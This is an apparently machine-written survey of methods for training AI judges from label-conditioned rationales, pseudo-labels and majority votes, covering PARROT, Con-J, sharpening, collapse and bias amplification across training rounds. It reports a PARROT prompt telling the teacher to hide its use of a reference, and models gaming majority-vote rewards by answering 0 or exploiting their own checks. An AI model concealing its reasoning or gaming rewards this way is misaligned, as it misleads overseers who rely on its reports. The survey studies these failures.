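Sampling produces no usable rationale when the model never reaches the labelled verdict. A developer can instead state the verdict in the prompt and ask for reasons that support it, which gives a label-conditioned rationale. In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used this approach, which they call Preference-Anchored Rationalization (PARROT), to train a judge of computer-generated and edited images. The verdict labels are about 80,000 human choices between two images, so only the rationales are pseudo-labels.

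The method starts from a piece of probability theory. Let x be the user's request and the two images, y the human choice and z a rationale that nobody recorded. The judge should give a high probability to y, but calculating that probability would mean adding up the contributions of every possible rationale. Wang, Wei and colleagues instead work with a quantity that can never exceed its logarithm, known as the evidence lower bound:

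log P(y | x) ≥ E[ log P(y | x, z) ] − KL[ q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x) ]

Here P is the judge being trained, or student, and q is the distribution of rationales that a teacher model writes when it knows the human choice. E is an average over those rationales. The first term is high when the rationale makes the human choice easy to predict. The second term measures how far the teacher's rationales differ from those the student would write without knowing that choice. Raising the bound therefore requires rationales that point to the human choice and that the student could have written without knowing it.

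In practice there are three phases:

1. **Generation.** The teacher, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, sees the request, the images and a hint that states the human preference. It compares the images on up to four aspects, such as faithfulness to the request and visual quality. For each aspect it writes a justification, a score for each image and the name of the winner, and it ends with a summary.
2. **Filtering.** The teacher receives the rationale without the hint and says which image is better. The pair stays only if this matches the human choice. About 72% of rationales survive.
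3. **Distillation.** A student with eight billion parameters learns to write the surviving rationales and verdicts from the request and images alone.

Image generators need scores for single images, so Wang, Wei and colleagues add a step that the bound doesn't cover. The teacher rates each image separately, with the surviving rationale as a reference. The prompt tells the teacher not to mention the reference and to write as if the assessment were its own. The student therefore learns from rationales that hide their use of the reference.

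The table shows the percentage of human choices that each judge predicted on three benchmarks. MMRB2 and GenAI-Bench test image generation and image editing separately.

| Judge | MMRB2, generation | MMRB2, editing | EditReward-Bench | GenAI-Bench, generation | GenAI-Bench, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 59.4 | 61.7 | 51.9 | 55.1 | 50.1 |
| Teacher | 64.1 | 67.3 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 76.3 |
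| Student, direct distillation | 57.4 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| Student, PARROT | 64.2 | 70.3 | 66.2 | 69.8 | 80.1 |

PARROT beats direct distillation by 6.8 points on generation in MMRB2 and by 17.3 points on editing in GenAI-Bench. Wang, Wei and colleagues credit the way they produce rationales, but the two methods also differ in human supervision. In direct distillation, the student copies a teacher that has not seen the human choices, while PARROT's student learns from rationales that all support those choices. Training a student on the same choices without rationales would separate the two effects, but the paper has no such control. Direct distillation is also a weak baseline, since on one test it left the student worse than no training.

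EditReward is the nearest substitute for the missing control. It is a model of similar size that outputs only a score and was trained on 200,000 human-labelled pairs. It scored 65.7% on editing in GenAI-Bench, while PARROT's seven-billion-parameter student scored 75.7%. This suggests that rationales help, although the two models also differ in other ways.

#### What the PARROT filter tests

A rationale written to fit a label may simply name the winner, in which case recovering the label from it proves very little. PARROT doesn't remove such statements before filtering. According to the paper's appendix, the teacher gets the whole rationale, including the scores and summary, and no step deletes the lines that name a winner for each aspect. A rationale that contains "Winner: A" four times will therefore pass, whatever reasons it gives.

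The prompt printed in the appendix also contains no images, so the teacher can't check a claim that the lettering in image B is distorted. Wang, Wei and colleagues report that the filter catches invented visual details. It may do so when the detail favours the wrong image, but an invented flaw in the losing image supports the correct label and gets through. The 72% survival rate mostly measures how often the teacher argued clearly for the side named in the hint.

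The bound doesn't rule out empty rationales either. In the extreme case, a rationale consists only of the words "A wins" or "B wins", and the teacher always writes "A wins" when the human choice is A. The label is certain given the rationale, so the first term is log 1, or zero, the highest value it can take. If the student gives "A wins" a probability of 0.7, the second term is log(1/0.7), and the bound comes to log 0.7, which is the log-probability the student gives to A. The bound therefore holds with equality, and maximising it amounts to training on the label alone.

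*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem under the name label leakage. Many metrics for rationale quality measure how much easier the answer becomes to predict once a model has read the rationale, so a rationale that repeats the answer scores very well. REV, a 2023 metric by Chen and colleagues, is meant to correct for this by counting only what the rationale adds to a bare sentence that combines the question and the answer.

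RORA first trains a small model to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and treats the words that model relies on most as leaks of the answer. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. The evaluating model then trains on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it to ignore the differences between them.

Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on yes-or-no questions that need several facts, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human rationale for that question is that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The plain measure in the table is RORA without its protection against leaks. Scores are comparable only within a column.

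| Rationale | Plain measure | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.673 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| The question turned into a statement | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

PARROT's filter most resembles the plain measure, which scores the bare answer more than five times as high as the facts. REV also scores the bare answer highest. RORA scores the facts above the bare answer, and appending the answer to the facts hardly changes their score.

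Leakage matters less when rationales don't state the answer so openly. When four language models wrote rationales in the ordinary way, the plain measure and RORA both gave the same ranking as human readers. But PARROT's format requires the teacher to name winners.

An obvious fix is to delete the winners and scores before the check. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar in a variant of their method. They told a model the human rating, asked it for explanations, removed every explicit mention of the rating and had another model check that the remaining text still led to it. On two of three tasks, rating guides built from these explanations worked about as well as guides built from sampled traces. On the third, story engagement, their agreement with people was 0.330, against 0.380 for guides built from sampled traces and 0.303 for the original guide.

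Deleting the rating doesn't remove every leak. A phrase like "a thin, confusing story" still implies a low score, and Jiang and colleagues note that leaks and real reasons are usually too entangled to separate cleanly. Deleting the rating also wouldn't show whether the stated reasons are true. To test that, the checking model would at least need access to the images or answers, and would have to assess each claim separately from the verdict.

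The quality of label-conditioned rationales also depends heavily on whether the label is correct. Shi and colleagues compared several prompts for generating rationales on language-understanding tasks, and two annotators scored 100 of the rationales. Including the correct label made the rationales clearly better, while incorrect labels led to repetitive and incoherent ones. PARROT uses human labels, which limits that risk, but a developer who applied the method to machine-made verdicts would face it more often.

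### Training on opposed judgements

Both methods described so far end by training the judge to imitate judgements whose verdicts matched the label. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, found that imitation did little to improve their judge. They suggest this is because correct judgements for different pairs can share almost all their words but reach opposite verdicts. One may fault the first answer's logic and pick the second, while another faults the second answer's logic and picks the first. A model can therefore learn the phrasing without learning when each version applies.

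Con-J trains the judge by contrasting each right judgement with a wrong one. The base model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, first judges each pair of answers eight times. Con-J then matches judgements that agree with the human label against ones that disagree or name no winner. If all eight judgements agree, there is nothing to contrast, so the model judges the answers twice more, once with the correct label as a hint and once with the wrong label, to produce a deliberate argument for the worse answer.

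The judge then trains by direct preference optimisation, or DPO. With j⁺ for the right judgement and j⁻ for the wrong one, the loss is

L = −log σ( η [ log π(j⁺)/π₀(j⁺) − log π(j⁻)/π₀(j⁻) ] )

where π is the probability under the judge in training, π₀ the probability under an unchanged copy of the original model, η a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the judge makes j⁺ more likely, and j⁻ less likely, relative to the original model. Ye and colleagues add a small amount of ordinary imitation of j⁺.

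Creative writing, mathematics and code each have their own judge, trained on 50,000 to 120,000 human-labelled pairs. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Imitation of right judgements only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Con-J without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Conventional reward model, no rationale | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |

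Imitation added at most two points, while the full method added eight to 22. Hints accounted for much of the gain in creative writing and mathematics, probably because they provide a contrast for pairs that the model judges the same way every time. The full method's advantage over a conventional reward model was significant only in creative writing.

DPO treats each judgement as a single piece of text, so it rewards or penalises a rationale according to the verdict that follows it. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the mathematics judge's rationales at six points in training, from 2,000 to 64,000 pairs of judgements. The rationales became more accurate but agreed less well with the judge's own verdicts. They think agreement probably fell because the labels concern only the verdict, which therefore improves faster than the reasoning.

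In one case, the judge compares two answers to a problem about how many metres of line soldiers must build on each of the last two days. The first answer is 700 and the second is 475, which is correct. The judge writes that the first is "straightforward and accurate" and that the second is also correct, then picks the second. When rationale and verdict matched poorly, the verdict was right only 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.0% overall.

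A wrong label does more damage in DPO than in imitation. If the tides pair were wrongly labelled B, imitation would add one bad example to the training set. DPO would also use the correct judgement, "B explains the wrong bulge, so A is better", as j⁻ and make it less likely. One human annotator labelled Con-J's data and a second checked the labels, which keeps such errors rare, but they would be more common with pseudo-labels.

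Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge*, apply the same idea to scores from 1 to 5. They first tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on existing collections of judgements with rationales. The tuned judge then wrote ten judgements for each of 5,000 training examples. The team paired judgements that gave the known score, which were preferred, with judgements that missed it by at least two points, which were rejected. After DPO on these pairs, they repeated the process with 500 more examples.

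Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 68% for the tuned judge to 76%. Rejection sampling, which fine-tunes only on the sampled judgements that gave the known score, left it at 67%. This result, like Con-J's, suggests that the gain comes from contrasting correct judgements with incorrect ones. But the Self-Taught Evaluator improved by 13 points on the same benchmark through imitation alone, so imitation can also succeed, perhaps with a much larger model and several rounds of fresh samples.

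Using known scores to choose the pairs also helped. In a separate comparison, the judge reached 75% with known scores and 72% with the majority score among its own samples. It reached at most 71% when it rated its own judgements to decide which to prefer, partly because it favoured judgements that awarded high scores.

Annotators preferred the final judge's rationales to the tuned judge's in 55% of comparisons, and to those of the judge trained by rejection sampling in 69%. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 62%, apparently the average of the two. Since 50% would mean no preference, the improvement over the tuned judge is modest.

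### Whether rationales improve the verdicts

Long rationales can interfere with learning verdicts, because the verdict then contributes little to the ordinary training loss. Shi and colleagues tested the effect on 34 Chinese datasets for tasks such as reading comprehension and topic classification. These tasks also pair a short label with a longer rationale, though they are not judging tasks. Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo wrote the rationales with the correct label in its prompt. The table shows average accuracy on five tasks for three model sizes.

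| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label, then rationale | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Separate losses for label and rationale | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Adding the rationale to the same training text as the label lowered accuracy at every model size. Rationales helped only when Shi and colleagues calculated separate losses for the label and the rationale and added them, so that the rationale's length no longer outweighed the label. Even with separate losses, the models did best when they gave the label directly at test time. The seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 81.8% when it wrote a rationale first.

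The self-rationalization experiments show a similar pattern on real judging. Before DPO, the judge tuned with rationales scored 69% on RewardBench in this comparison, while one tuned on scores alone reached 72%. DPO reversed the order by raising the judge with rationales to 76%. But when Trivedi and colleagues told that judge to give its score without a rationale, it still reached 74%, so most of its gain didn't depend on writing reasons while judging.

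Con-J did about equally well on ordinary mathematics pairs with and without rationales. Ye and colleagues found a difference when they deliberately biased the training data by making the preferred answers wordier. When every training pair had this bias, the judge that wrote rationales chose correctly in 58.7% of ordinary test pairs where the shorter answer was better, compared with 47.1% for the judge that didn't write them. Training on rationales seems to have kept the judge from relying entirely on length, though 58.7% is still poor.

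A rationale might help more if training rewarded it for helping. Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, split the judge into two small models at Apple. An explainer assesses the answer on several criteria, and a rater reads the assessment along with the answer and predicts the human rating. The explainer first imitates a larger teacher. It then trains by reinforcement learning with the reward

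R = log p(r | x, y, e)

where x is the request, y the answer under assessment, e the explanation and r the rating that a person gave. An explanation earns more when it leads the rater to give the human rating a higher probability.

This is nearly the same quantity as the first term of PARROT's bound, but leakage is less of a danger. PARROT's teacher is given the human choice when it writes, so it can repeat that choice. The explainer is not given the human rating for the current answer, so any rating it states is a prediction, and earns a high reward only if the prediction is good.

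The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and human ratings on four tasks. The first two columns are for conventional reward models.

| Task | Rating only | Reasoning, then rating | Explainer that imitates its teacher | Explainer trained on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of summaries | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Safety of an AI assistant | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
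| Book recommendations | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Quality of generated images | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Reasoning before the rating helped on summaries and images but hurt on safety and books. Explanations copied from a teacher also did worse than the plain rating model on safety and books. Only the explainer trained on the reward beat the plain rating model on all four tasks. Rationales can therefore improve verdicts, but this evidence suggests that having a stronger model write them isn't enough.

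The reward depends on how an explanation affects the rater, so a higher reward may not mean a better explanation for anyone else. Ghari and colleagues asked another language model whether each explanation cited relevant evidence and connected it to the task. It accepted 97.7% of the explanations of summary ratings before reinforcement learning and 98.2% after. For book recommendations, it accepted 99.9% both times, although the correlation with human ratings had risen from 0.25 to 0.35. The test may be too lenient to detect an improvement, since the model still accepted 84.6% of the book explanations when the team replaced parts of them with generic text.

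## How a judge trained on its own labels confirms its own errors

When a judge's verdict labels come from its own votes, its mistakes can become its training data. Arazo and colleagues call this confirmation bias. A model fits the wrong labels it predicted, becomes more confident in them and then tends to be harder to correct. They studied image classifiers, but the loop works the same way in a judge. Suppose a judge compares the tides answers nine times and six times picks B, which explains the wrong bulge.

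1. B has the majority, so the label says that B is better.
2. Training makes the six judgements for B more likely and the three for A less likely.
3. The next time the pair comes up, the judge picks B seven or eight times out of nine.
4. The label is B again, with a larger majority behind it and fewer judgements for A to set against it.

No step checks whether B is correct. The steps strengthen whichever verdict the judge already favoured for each pair, whether that verdict is wrong, as here, or correct.

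A network that learns from its own wrong labels can lose a lot of accuracy. Arazo and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 4,000 true labels and pseudo-labels for the rest. The network fitted its training labels closely but got 11.4% of new images wrong. Blending pairs of images and their labels, which makes a network less confident, cut the error to 7.2%. With only 500 true labels, or about one in each batch of 100 images, the error was 32.1% even with blending. The team therefore set a minimum number of true labels for every batch.

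### Accuracy can rise while errors harden

For a hypothetical judge, 70% of pairs are easy and 30% are hard. It is right with probability 0.8 on each easy pair and 0.3 on each hard pair, so its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 65%. If the majority of nine votes sets each label, the label is right on 98% of the easy pairs and 10% of the hard ones, or about 72% of all pairs.

Now suppose that each round of training doubles the odds of the judge's more likely verdict on every pair. All figures are percentages.

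| Rounds of training | Right on easy pairs | Right on hard pairs | Overall accuracy | Judgements that match the judge's usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 30.0 | 65.0 | 77.0 |
| 1 | 88.9 | 17.6 | 67.5 | 86.9 |
| 3 | 97.0 | 5.1 | 69.4 | 96.4 |
| No limit | 100.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 |

A developer who tests this judge against human labels will see a gain of five points, but the judge's accuracy on the hard pairs has fallen from 30% to zero. Before training, a 5–4 vote is right only 52% of the time and a unanimous vote 89% of the time, so the developer could send the close votes to a person. After full sharpening, every vote is unanimous and 30% of them are wrong, so the developer can no longer use the vote split to find likely errors.

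Collecting more votes doesn't fix this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse questions with two possible answers, which is also the situation of a judge choosing between A and B. If a model is right with probability ρ, the chance that the majority of m samples differs from the model's more likely answer is at most

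exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

More votes therefore make the label more likely to match the answer the model already gives most often. Going from nine votes to 25 in the example raises label accuracy on the easy pairs from 98% to almost 100%, but cuts it on the hard pairs from 10% to 2%. Overall accuracy falls slightly, from 71.6% to 70.5%. Wang and colleagues point out that a model usually can't detect such errors without outside information, because a large majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

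A common safeguard against noisy labels is to take a majority vote over several runs of the model. *GRAM-R²* (2025), which describes a reward model that labels new pairs for its own further training, names the spread of errors from noisy labels as a principal challenge and uses such a vote to make the labels more stable. The vote removes errors due to chance in sampling, but not those that the model makes most of the time.

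### Sharpening

The made-up judge is a special case of a result that He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They call the process sharpening because training concentrates a model's probability on the outputs that were already most likely, whether or not they are correct.

In their setting, a model samples several responses to a question. Each response earns 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise. A penalty of strength β limits how far the model can move from its current behaviour. If p is the current probability of the majority answer, the best possible value after one round is

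p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). The table above uses a factor of 2. A real training step usually moves only part of the way towards p′.

Their Theorem 1 assumes that the majority answer never changes during training and that every update raises its probability. Under these conditions p approaches 1, and the model ends up giving only the answer that had the majority at the start. Its ways of reasoning towards that answer keep their original proportions.

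The proof needs slightly more than the second condition, because a probability that rises by ever smaller amounts could level off below 1. He and colleagues therefore assume that each update moves p at least a fixed fraction of the way to p′. They also state that the remaining gap, 1 − p, shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round, but this rate is exact only when every update reaches p′.

They tested the prediction on four mathematics problems, training a model on one at a time and drawing 1,024 samples per step. The most common answer to each problem initially made up 7% to 15% of the samples. After 50 steps it made up 98.5% to 99.8%, and no other answer had overtaken it on any of the problems.

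In another experiment, they trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. On 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in its original answer, whether that was right or wrong. On the other three, training corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong.

### Why accuracy rises and then falls

He and colleagues found that on larger datasets, accuracy first improved and then collapsed. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open-weight model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority-vote rewards. On three sets of competition problems, it initially matched or beat the same model trained on the true answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward for agreement kept rising.

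The team also tried four rewards based on the model's own confidence. They tuned the settings for all five methods, and nearly every version eventually got worse. The methods failed in different ways:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, since every extra word lowers that probability.
- Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led to repetition, since a repeated word is easy to predict.
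- Majority voting was among the slowest to decline, but even with the most stable settings it collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

The theorem explains the rise in accuracy better than the fall. If no majority ever changed, the model would end up right on exactly the training problems where its first majority was right, and its accuracy on the training set would level off, as it does at 70% in the example. Accuracy can fall below that level only if some correct majorities become wrong, which breaks the theorem's first condition. The theorem applies to each question in isolation, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one question can change the majority on another.

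A developer without true answers can't see the fall directly. He et al. suggest using the time a model takes to collapse as an easy way to choose between models, because those that lasted longer also gained more from training on true answers. They describe this test as needing no true answers, but they define collapse by comparing the rewards with the correct ones.

### Two collapses

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards. Its accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. The model had learned to give 0 as its final answer to every question.

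The paper includes two responses from step 846. One question asks how to prepare a sugar solution with 100 g of water. The model correctly calculates that the solution needs 68.4 g of sucrose, then gives its final answer as 0. The other question asks for the top speed of a wheel slowed by friction, and the model again derives the right formula but answers 0. Both responses earned full marks because all the sampled responses agreed.

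Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could satisfy a majority vote by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. A model that learns this trick may keep most of its abilities. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that after majority-vote training on mathematics collapsed, the model did much worse on mathematics tests but about as well as before on tests of coding and general knowledge. The paper suggests that the model had learned to put an agreed wrong answer in the box for final answers.

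Wang and colleagues describe a collapse in which almost all the majority answers were wrong from the start. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a difficult American mathematics competition. The model initially solved these problems in only 0.8% of attempts. During training, the share of samples that matched the majority answer rose towards 100%, while the labels stayed almost entirely wrong and accuracy fell to zero.

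### When wrong votes do little harm

Wrong votes can still push training in a useful direction. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that studying one question at a time overstates the danger, because training combines the adjustments from a whole batch of questions into a single update. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions had a far larger effect.

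Errors that push the model in unrelated directions mostly cancel out, while correct labels tend to push in a common direction and add up. Quadrupling the batch size roughly halves the effect of unrelated errors relative to that of correct labels, but a larger batch doesn't help if the errors share a direction.

Wilson and colleagues compared the updates produced by various rewards with the update the true answers would produce. In the table, 1 means the two updates point the same way on average, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means they partly oppose each other. The values are estimates, so they can slightly exceed 1.

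| Reward | Responses given the wrong reward | Agreement with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True rewards, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True rewards, some flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True rewards, more flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Scores from a conventional reward model | Not applicable | 0.982 |

The length-based flips took the reward away from the longest correct responses and gave it to the shortest incorrect ones. These flips nearly ruined the direction of training, while random flips at the same error rate left it unchanged.

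This can help even when a question has the wrong label. In the first batch for one model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the team estimates that the update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them. The benefit also extended to new problems. The majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 training steps, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

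Rewards based on true answers still worked better. Over those 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-vote majority on the full test set rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards, and to 84.5% with true ones. The run was also far shorter than the 1,000 steps at which He and colleagues saw their most stable version collapse. Wilson and colleagues found that errors in successive updates already tended slightly to point the same way, so they could build up over a longer run. They add that Qwen models, which they trained, can improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness.

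#### Small datasets and fixed errors

Using a small dataset can also prevent a collapse. He et al. repeated their majority-vote training with different numbers of problems, always for 600 steps. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They suspect that the model memorises a small set without changing its general behaviour much.

They then chose 32 problems on which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. Within 100 steps every label was wrong, yet the model improved on two other sets of competition problems. This result may differ from the AIME collapse partly because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the same 30 problems they used for training.

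But using a small dataset doesn't always prevent collapse. Wang and colleagues also tested a method that rewards confidence, and it collapsed on a set of 83 problems that the model had solved in 34% of attempts before this training.

Models can tolerate many wrong labels if those labels don't change during training. Rahman and colleagues replaced the true answers to some training questions with the model's own most common wrong answers. Corrupting up to 30% of the questions did little harm in most settings. Qwen models tolerated 70% corruption on mathematics and science, while Llama models got worse at 50%. These labels came from the model's own errors, but they were fixed, so later changes in the model couldn't affect them. With majority-vote labels, only the models with specialised mathematical training improved.

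### What carries over to judges

All these experiments use problems with checkable answers, and none trains a judge to compare open-ended answers. The sharpening theorem still applies to judges, because it requires only a final answer to vote on, such as a verdict. It is less certain how often judges would collapse or benefit from wrong votes.

Majority voting should be less reliable for a judge than for a model solving mathematics problems. There are many ways to get a calculation wrong, so if a model is right in 40% of attempts and its errors are spread over a dozen answers, the correct answer will usually get the most votes. A judge has only two possible verdicts. If it is right 40% of the time on a pair, the other 60% of its judgements all give the same wrong verdict. Voting helps only on pairs where the judge is right more than half the time.

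A judge also has an easy equivalent of answering 0, which is to choose the first answer every time and so win every vote. Because developers usually put the answers in random order, its accuracy would fall to about 50%. On difficult pairs, where it might have started at 60%, the developer would see a loss of ten points and might not suspect a collapse.

Judging each pair in both orders exposes this failure. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), which covers judges of answers about images, keeps a judgement for training only if the judge reaches the expected verdict in both orders. A judge that always chose the first answer would therefore supply no training examples. Arazo and colleagues penalise a classifier for assigning every image to the same class, and a developer could similarly penalise a judge that chooses the first answer much more or less than half the time.

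Neither safeguard stops a judge from always choosing the longer answer, because that judge gives the same verdict in every vote and in either order. This bias resembles the length rule in the experiments by Wilson and colleagues. Their reassuring results depend on errors that differ from question to question, whereas a preference for length or a familiar style can affect thousands of pairs in the same way. Wrong votes are therefore more likely to accumulate in judges than in mathematics, though none of these studies measured this.

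The strength of a shared bias also matters. The conventional reward model in the table has preferences that recur across questions, yet its update differed only slightly from the true one. That was a single update on mathematics problems, and the reward model wasn't learning from its own scores. A small, consistent bias could still build up over many updates.

Some evidence suggests that a model can improve by checking its own work. He and colleagues had models combine given numbers to reach a target and then assess their own solutions. Around step 200 the rewards became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checks, but their accuracy recovered and the model's solutions kept improving. An instruction-tuned model's accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. Checking such a solution takes only simple arithmetic, even when finding it is hard. The tides pair has no such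 simple check, because a judge has to understand the far-side bulge to see what is wrong with answer B.

Evidence from judges trained only on their own votes is limited. Liang and colleagues, who built the self-training judge ConsistRM, note that generative reward models have commonly relied on supervised signals and multi-stage pipelines to get good labels or reasoning.

A constructed label does not change when the judge does, so the judge's wrong verdicts cannot become its training labels. Its poor reasons can still enter the training data, because rejection sampling keeps even a poor reason when the verdict matches the label, and the next version of the judge learns to repeat it.

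## Whether a bias grows over repeated rounds of training

A bias that a judge learns from its predecessor's judgements may become weaker or stronger. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, its judgements train the next judge, and so on for ten rounds. The bias persists if the tenth judge still picks the longer answer about 60% of the time, decays if the figure falls back towards 50%, and grows if it climbs to 80% or 90%. The theory of sharpening suggests that growth is likely, but it covers a model that keeps training on its own majority votes, and developers can run the rounds in other ways.

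### Seven traits over many rounds

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested which of the three outcomes occurs. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The team gave a model a trait by training it on a small set of examples, had it write new training data, trained the next model on that data and repeated the cycle. The seven traits were a mystical tone ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, misalignment in the form of risky financial advice, and pessimism about Nvidia's shares.

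GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as showing growth if, in at least one round from the fourth onwards, the score was at least 15 points above that of the model that first received the trait.

The team used three kinds of training:

- **Chat training.** The model answers questions about personal dilemmas, and the next model learns to imitate the answers. Each round restarts from the initial model.
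- **Document training.** The model continues a neutral opening, such as "Teenager wins national science competition", and the next model learns to imitate the documents. Each round again restarts from the initial model.
- **Preference training.** The next model trains by DPO, with the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the initial model's answers as the rejected ones. Each round continues from the latest model.

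Under chat training, traits mostly persisted or decayed. The lucky trait grew when the team used 24 examples to create it, but with 26 examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. With enough data, bliss lasted for 20 rounds without growing. The team also used new random seeds to repeat the runs in which a trait had grown. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats that started from the original model with the trait, but in only one of 170 that created that model again. The second figure makes growth look more fragile than it is, because many of the new models never acquired the trait properly and so had nothing to amplify.

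Document training produced growth in 12 of 270 runs: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment.

Under preference training, the lucky and bliss traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. When Roe and colleagues restarted each round from the initial model, growth occurred only with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and even then the scores stopped rising after the second round.

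When the bias grew under chat or document training, it usually damaged the model. One model reached nearly the maximum lucky score by writing little except lucky emojis. Models whose bias grew under preference training wrote much shorter sentences but mostly remained coherent, so a developer would be less likely to notice the problem.

### Why restarting matters

If each round restarts from the initial model, bias can carry over from earlier rounds only through the training data, not through the weights. This makes a large difference in preference training.

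Let b be how much stronger the trait is in the latest model than in the initial one. Imitation moves a model a fraction s of the distance from its starting point to the data. A model restarted from the initial one therefore reaches s × b, while a model that continues from b already matches the data, so it doesn't change. Preference training moves a model in the direction from the rejected answers to the preferred ones. These differ by b, so each round adds s × b to the model's starting level.

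| Training | Starting point | Strength after one round | After four rounds, if b = 10 and s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Initial model | s × b | 0.6 |
| Imitation | Latest model | b | 10 |
| Preference | Initial model | s × b | 0.6 |
| Preference | Latest model | (1 + s) × b | 51 |

With restarts, preference training can make a trait grow only if s is above 1, meaning a single round more than reproduces the trait. A large dataset and a constant learning rate both raise s, which may explain the exception. The arithmetic also fits another test, in which Roe and colleagues continued document training from the latest model and saw no growth. The arithmetic leaves out chance, which presumably caused some of the growth under imitation.

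The Self-Taught Evaluator learns by imitating judgements and restarts from the initial model every round, which is similar to the conditions in which bias rarely grew. Bias would be much more likely to grow in a judge that trains by DPO, continues from the previous round's model and always prefers its latest judgements to its original ones.

However, these results may not carry over to judges. The traits were personas and beliefs, and a preference for long answers might spread differently. The preference training was designed to always treat the latest model's answer as the better one, whereas a judge's preferred judgement usually has to match a verdict label. The datasets were also small, and another language model scored the traits. It could have missed a subtle change or mistaken a change of style for a stronger trait.

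Restarting also fails to prevent some kinds of deterioration. Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety in models that train on the output of earlier models. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied it in models that write their own practice questions. Every round restarted from the same base model, and a stronger model checked the answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct still became more uneven. It improved at handling money and data, which it already did well, and got worse at algebra and scheduling.

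Luo and colleagues suggest that, without guidance, a model writes too many questions about what it can already do. Correct answers don't fix this imbalance. When they asked for questions that targeted weak skills, Qwen-3-4B averaged 72.9% on four reasoning tests, compared with 71.5% without this guidance and 71.1% before training. A judge could similarly improve on ordinary chat while getting worse at rare comparisons that depend on one fact.

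### Mistakes that a judge shares with the answer's author

A bias that never grows can still do lasting harm if the labeller, the judge and the judged model all share it. Suppose a model writes answer B to the tides question because it can't correctly explain the far-side bulge. If the same model is the judge, it will probably choose B for the same reason.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues called it "self-enhancement bias" but had too little data to tell whether it was real. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) distinguishes self-preference from self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from text written by people or other models. A model can favour its own writing without recognising it.

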